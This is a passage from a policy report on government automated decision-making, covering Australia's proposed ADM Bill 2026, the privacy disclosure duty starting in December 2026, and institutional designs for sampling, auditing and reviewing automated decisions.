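- Agencies must assess the risks before they automate, and high-risk uses face stricter controls.
- People affected by an automated decision must receive notice and a meaningful explanation.
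- In high-risk uses, a human must be able to override the result.
- People keep their existing ways of having a decision reviewed.
- The public can consult a register of systems, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman can review and audit them.

Chaney's policy paper explains the reasons for these parts and sometimes proposes more. It defines automated decision-making as any automated process that makes a decision or materially influences one, whether or not it uses AI. The government's current policy on AI in public bodies, from December 2025, is not legislation and doesn't cover most automated tools, because they apply fixed rules. Chaney's wider definition would cover Robodebt and the aged care tool. For high-risk decisions, Chaney also wants a quick internal review and a tribunal that can make the decision again by hand.

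Some parts of the proposal look weaker. If agencies rate their own systems, as Canadian departments do, they have an incentive to find them low-risk. The paper proposes that a human check every high-risk decision, but it sets no standard for how well that person must do. It does recommend that agencies keep testing their tools, which would be much more concrete if they had to re-decide a random sample of cases without seeing the original decisions and publish the results. Chaney also accepts that low-risk uses might carry no right of review, to prevent too many requests. This is reasonable for a single small error, but less so for one that a program repeats 50,000 times.

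The paper also proposes publishing how each system works, including its weights and the results of pre-launch tests. It allows exceptions where a vendor claims commercial confidentiality or where people might game the system, but says these should be rare. Vendors will probably claim confidentiality often.

In a survey Kate Chaney MP ran of her constituents, more than 80% of respondents felt uncomfortable about the government using automated systems to make decisions about them (*Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). The 761 respondents chose to take part and live in one electorate, so the result is weak evidence of what Australians in general think. Support from organisations that work with affected people is better evidence that the problem is real. The head of the Council on the Ageing told The Medical Republic that people need access to a real person with authority to review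 and change a decision (*No more Robodebt*, 2026).

The bill has reached its second reading in the House of Representatives, and OPAX records no votes on it. It is unlikely to pass, because Labor has a majority there and is working on its own framework. According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, the government accepted the Royal Commission's recommendation to consider legislation. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. On 20 July 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), the government listed a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies among its AI safety priorities. The government's announcement, *AI Consumer safety priorities*, covers the framework in one sentence, makes the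 Attorney-General responsible for it and gives no timetable. In September her spokesperson told the Kyabram Free Press that the department was still consulting.

A narrower duty starts on 10 December 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025) explains that organisations under Australia's privacy law must then describe their use of automated decisions in their privacy policies. The privacy regulator, the OAIC, asked for views on how this should work in its *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026). The duty will at least make more agencies disclose their use of automated decisions. The regulator confirmed in January 2026 that at least 23 agencies used them and only four said so explicitly on their websites. But few tenants or pensioners read privacy policies, and a general description won't tell people that a machine decided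 their own case.

The OAIC's *AGD consultation paper use of automated decision making by government* recommends a common recording standard that feeds a central register, including notices of unintended harm. It also suggests requiring agencies to record what information goes into a system and where it came from. A reviewer could then trace a wrong income figure to its source without asking the agency that made the mistake.

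### Cost, independence and skills

Checking a sample takes much less staff time than checking everything. If officials spend half an hour on each of 1,000 random cases and 20 minutes on each of 5,000 flagged ones, the housing office needs about 2,200 hours a year. Spending five minutes on every file would take 8,300 hours. With sampling, officials still don't read most decisions, so the city should use some of the time saved to make it easy to object.

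The people with the best access to an automated system usually work for the authority that wants to keep it, and independent reviewers tend to get involved after the system has done harm. An authority could reduce this problem by sharing the work with an outside body. If a city automates housing decisions, for example, an audit office or ombudsman could draw a sample of cases, and the city's own officials, who know housing law, could decide them again. The outside body would settle disputes about what counts as an error and publish the error rate. It would need only a few staff for this, and the city could not quietly pick easy cases for the review.

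Skills are probably scarcer than money. Checking these decisions takes one person who knows when overtime counts as income and another who can test how a learned model treats carers. A small town is unlikely to employ both. If 50 towns buy the same program, a national team could test it once for all of them, but each town would still have to sample its own decisions, because its registers and tenants differ from those of other towns.

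The four views require different things of these institutions. If an official must make every decision, the most important institution is the one that measures whether she actually does. This could be a quality unit that plants errors among her cases and reports how many she catches, and staffing levels would depend on the result.

If machines may decide only where the law leaves no choice, someone outside the authority has to judge which decisions qualify. A parliamentary committee can do this for each new statute, and courts can do it later if a person challenges the classification. The other safeguards can come from the German tax model, which has a field where people can report unusual facts, an official who reads it, and a random sample that shows which facts the program does not collect.

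Safeguards can replace the official only if they end with review by a person who has full power to remake the decision. A tribunal that could only rerun the tool would not meet this condition. Because most people don't appeal, the authority also needs a duty to search for similar cases whenever a review finds a fault in the system, and an ombudsman needs the power to investigate if the authority fails to search.

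Checking the system instead of each decision requires an institution that can refuse permission before launch and order a stop afterwards. Hardly any existing body has both powers over automated decisions in general. Data protection authorities come closest, but their mandate covers only personal data. Chaney's bill would give the Ombudsman a role in auditing systems, but the Ombudsman can usually only recommend. A regulator that could suspend a benefits system would also need a plan for the thousands of people still waiting for their money, so the authority would have to keep enough trained officials to decide urgent cases by hand.
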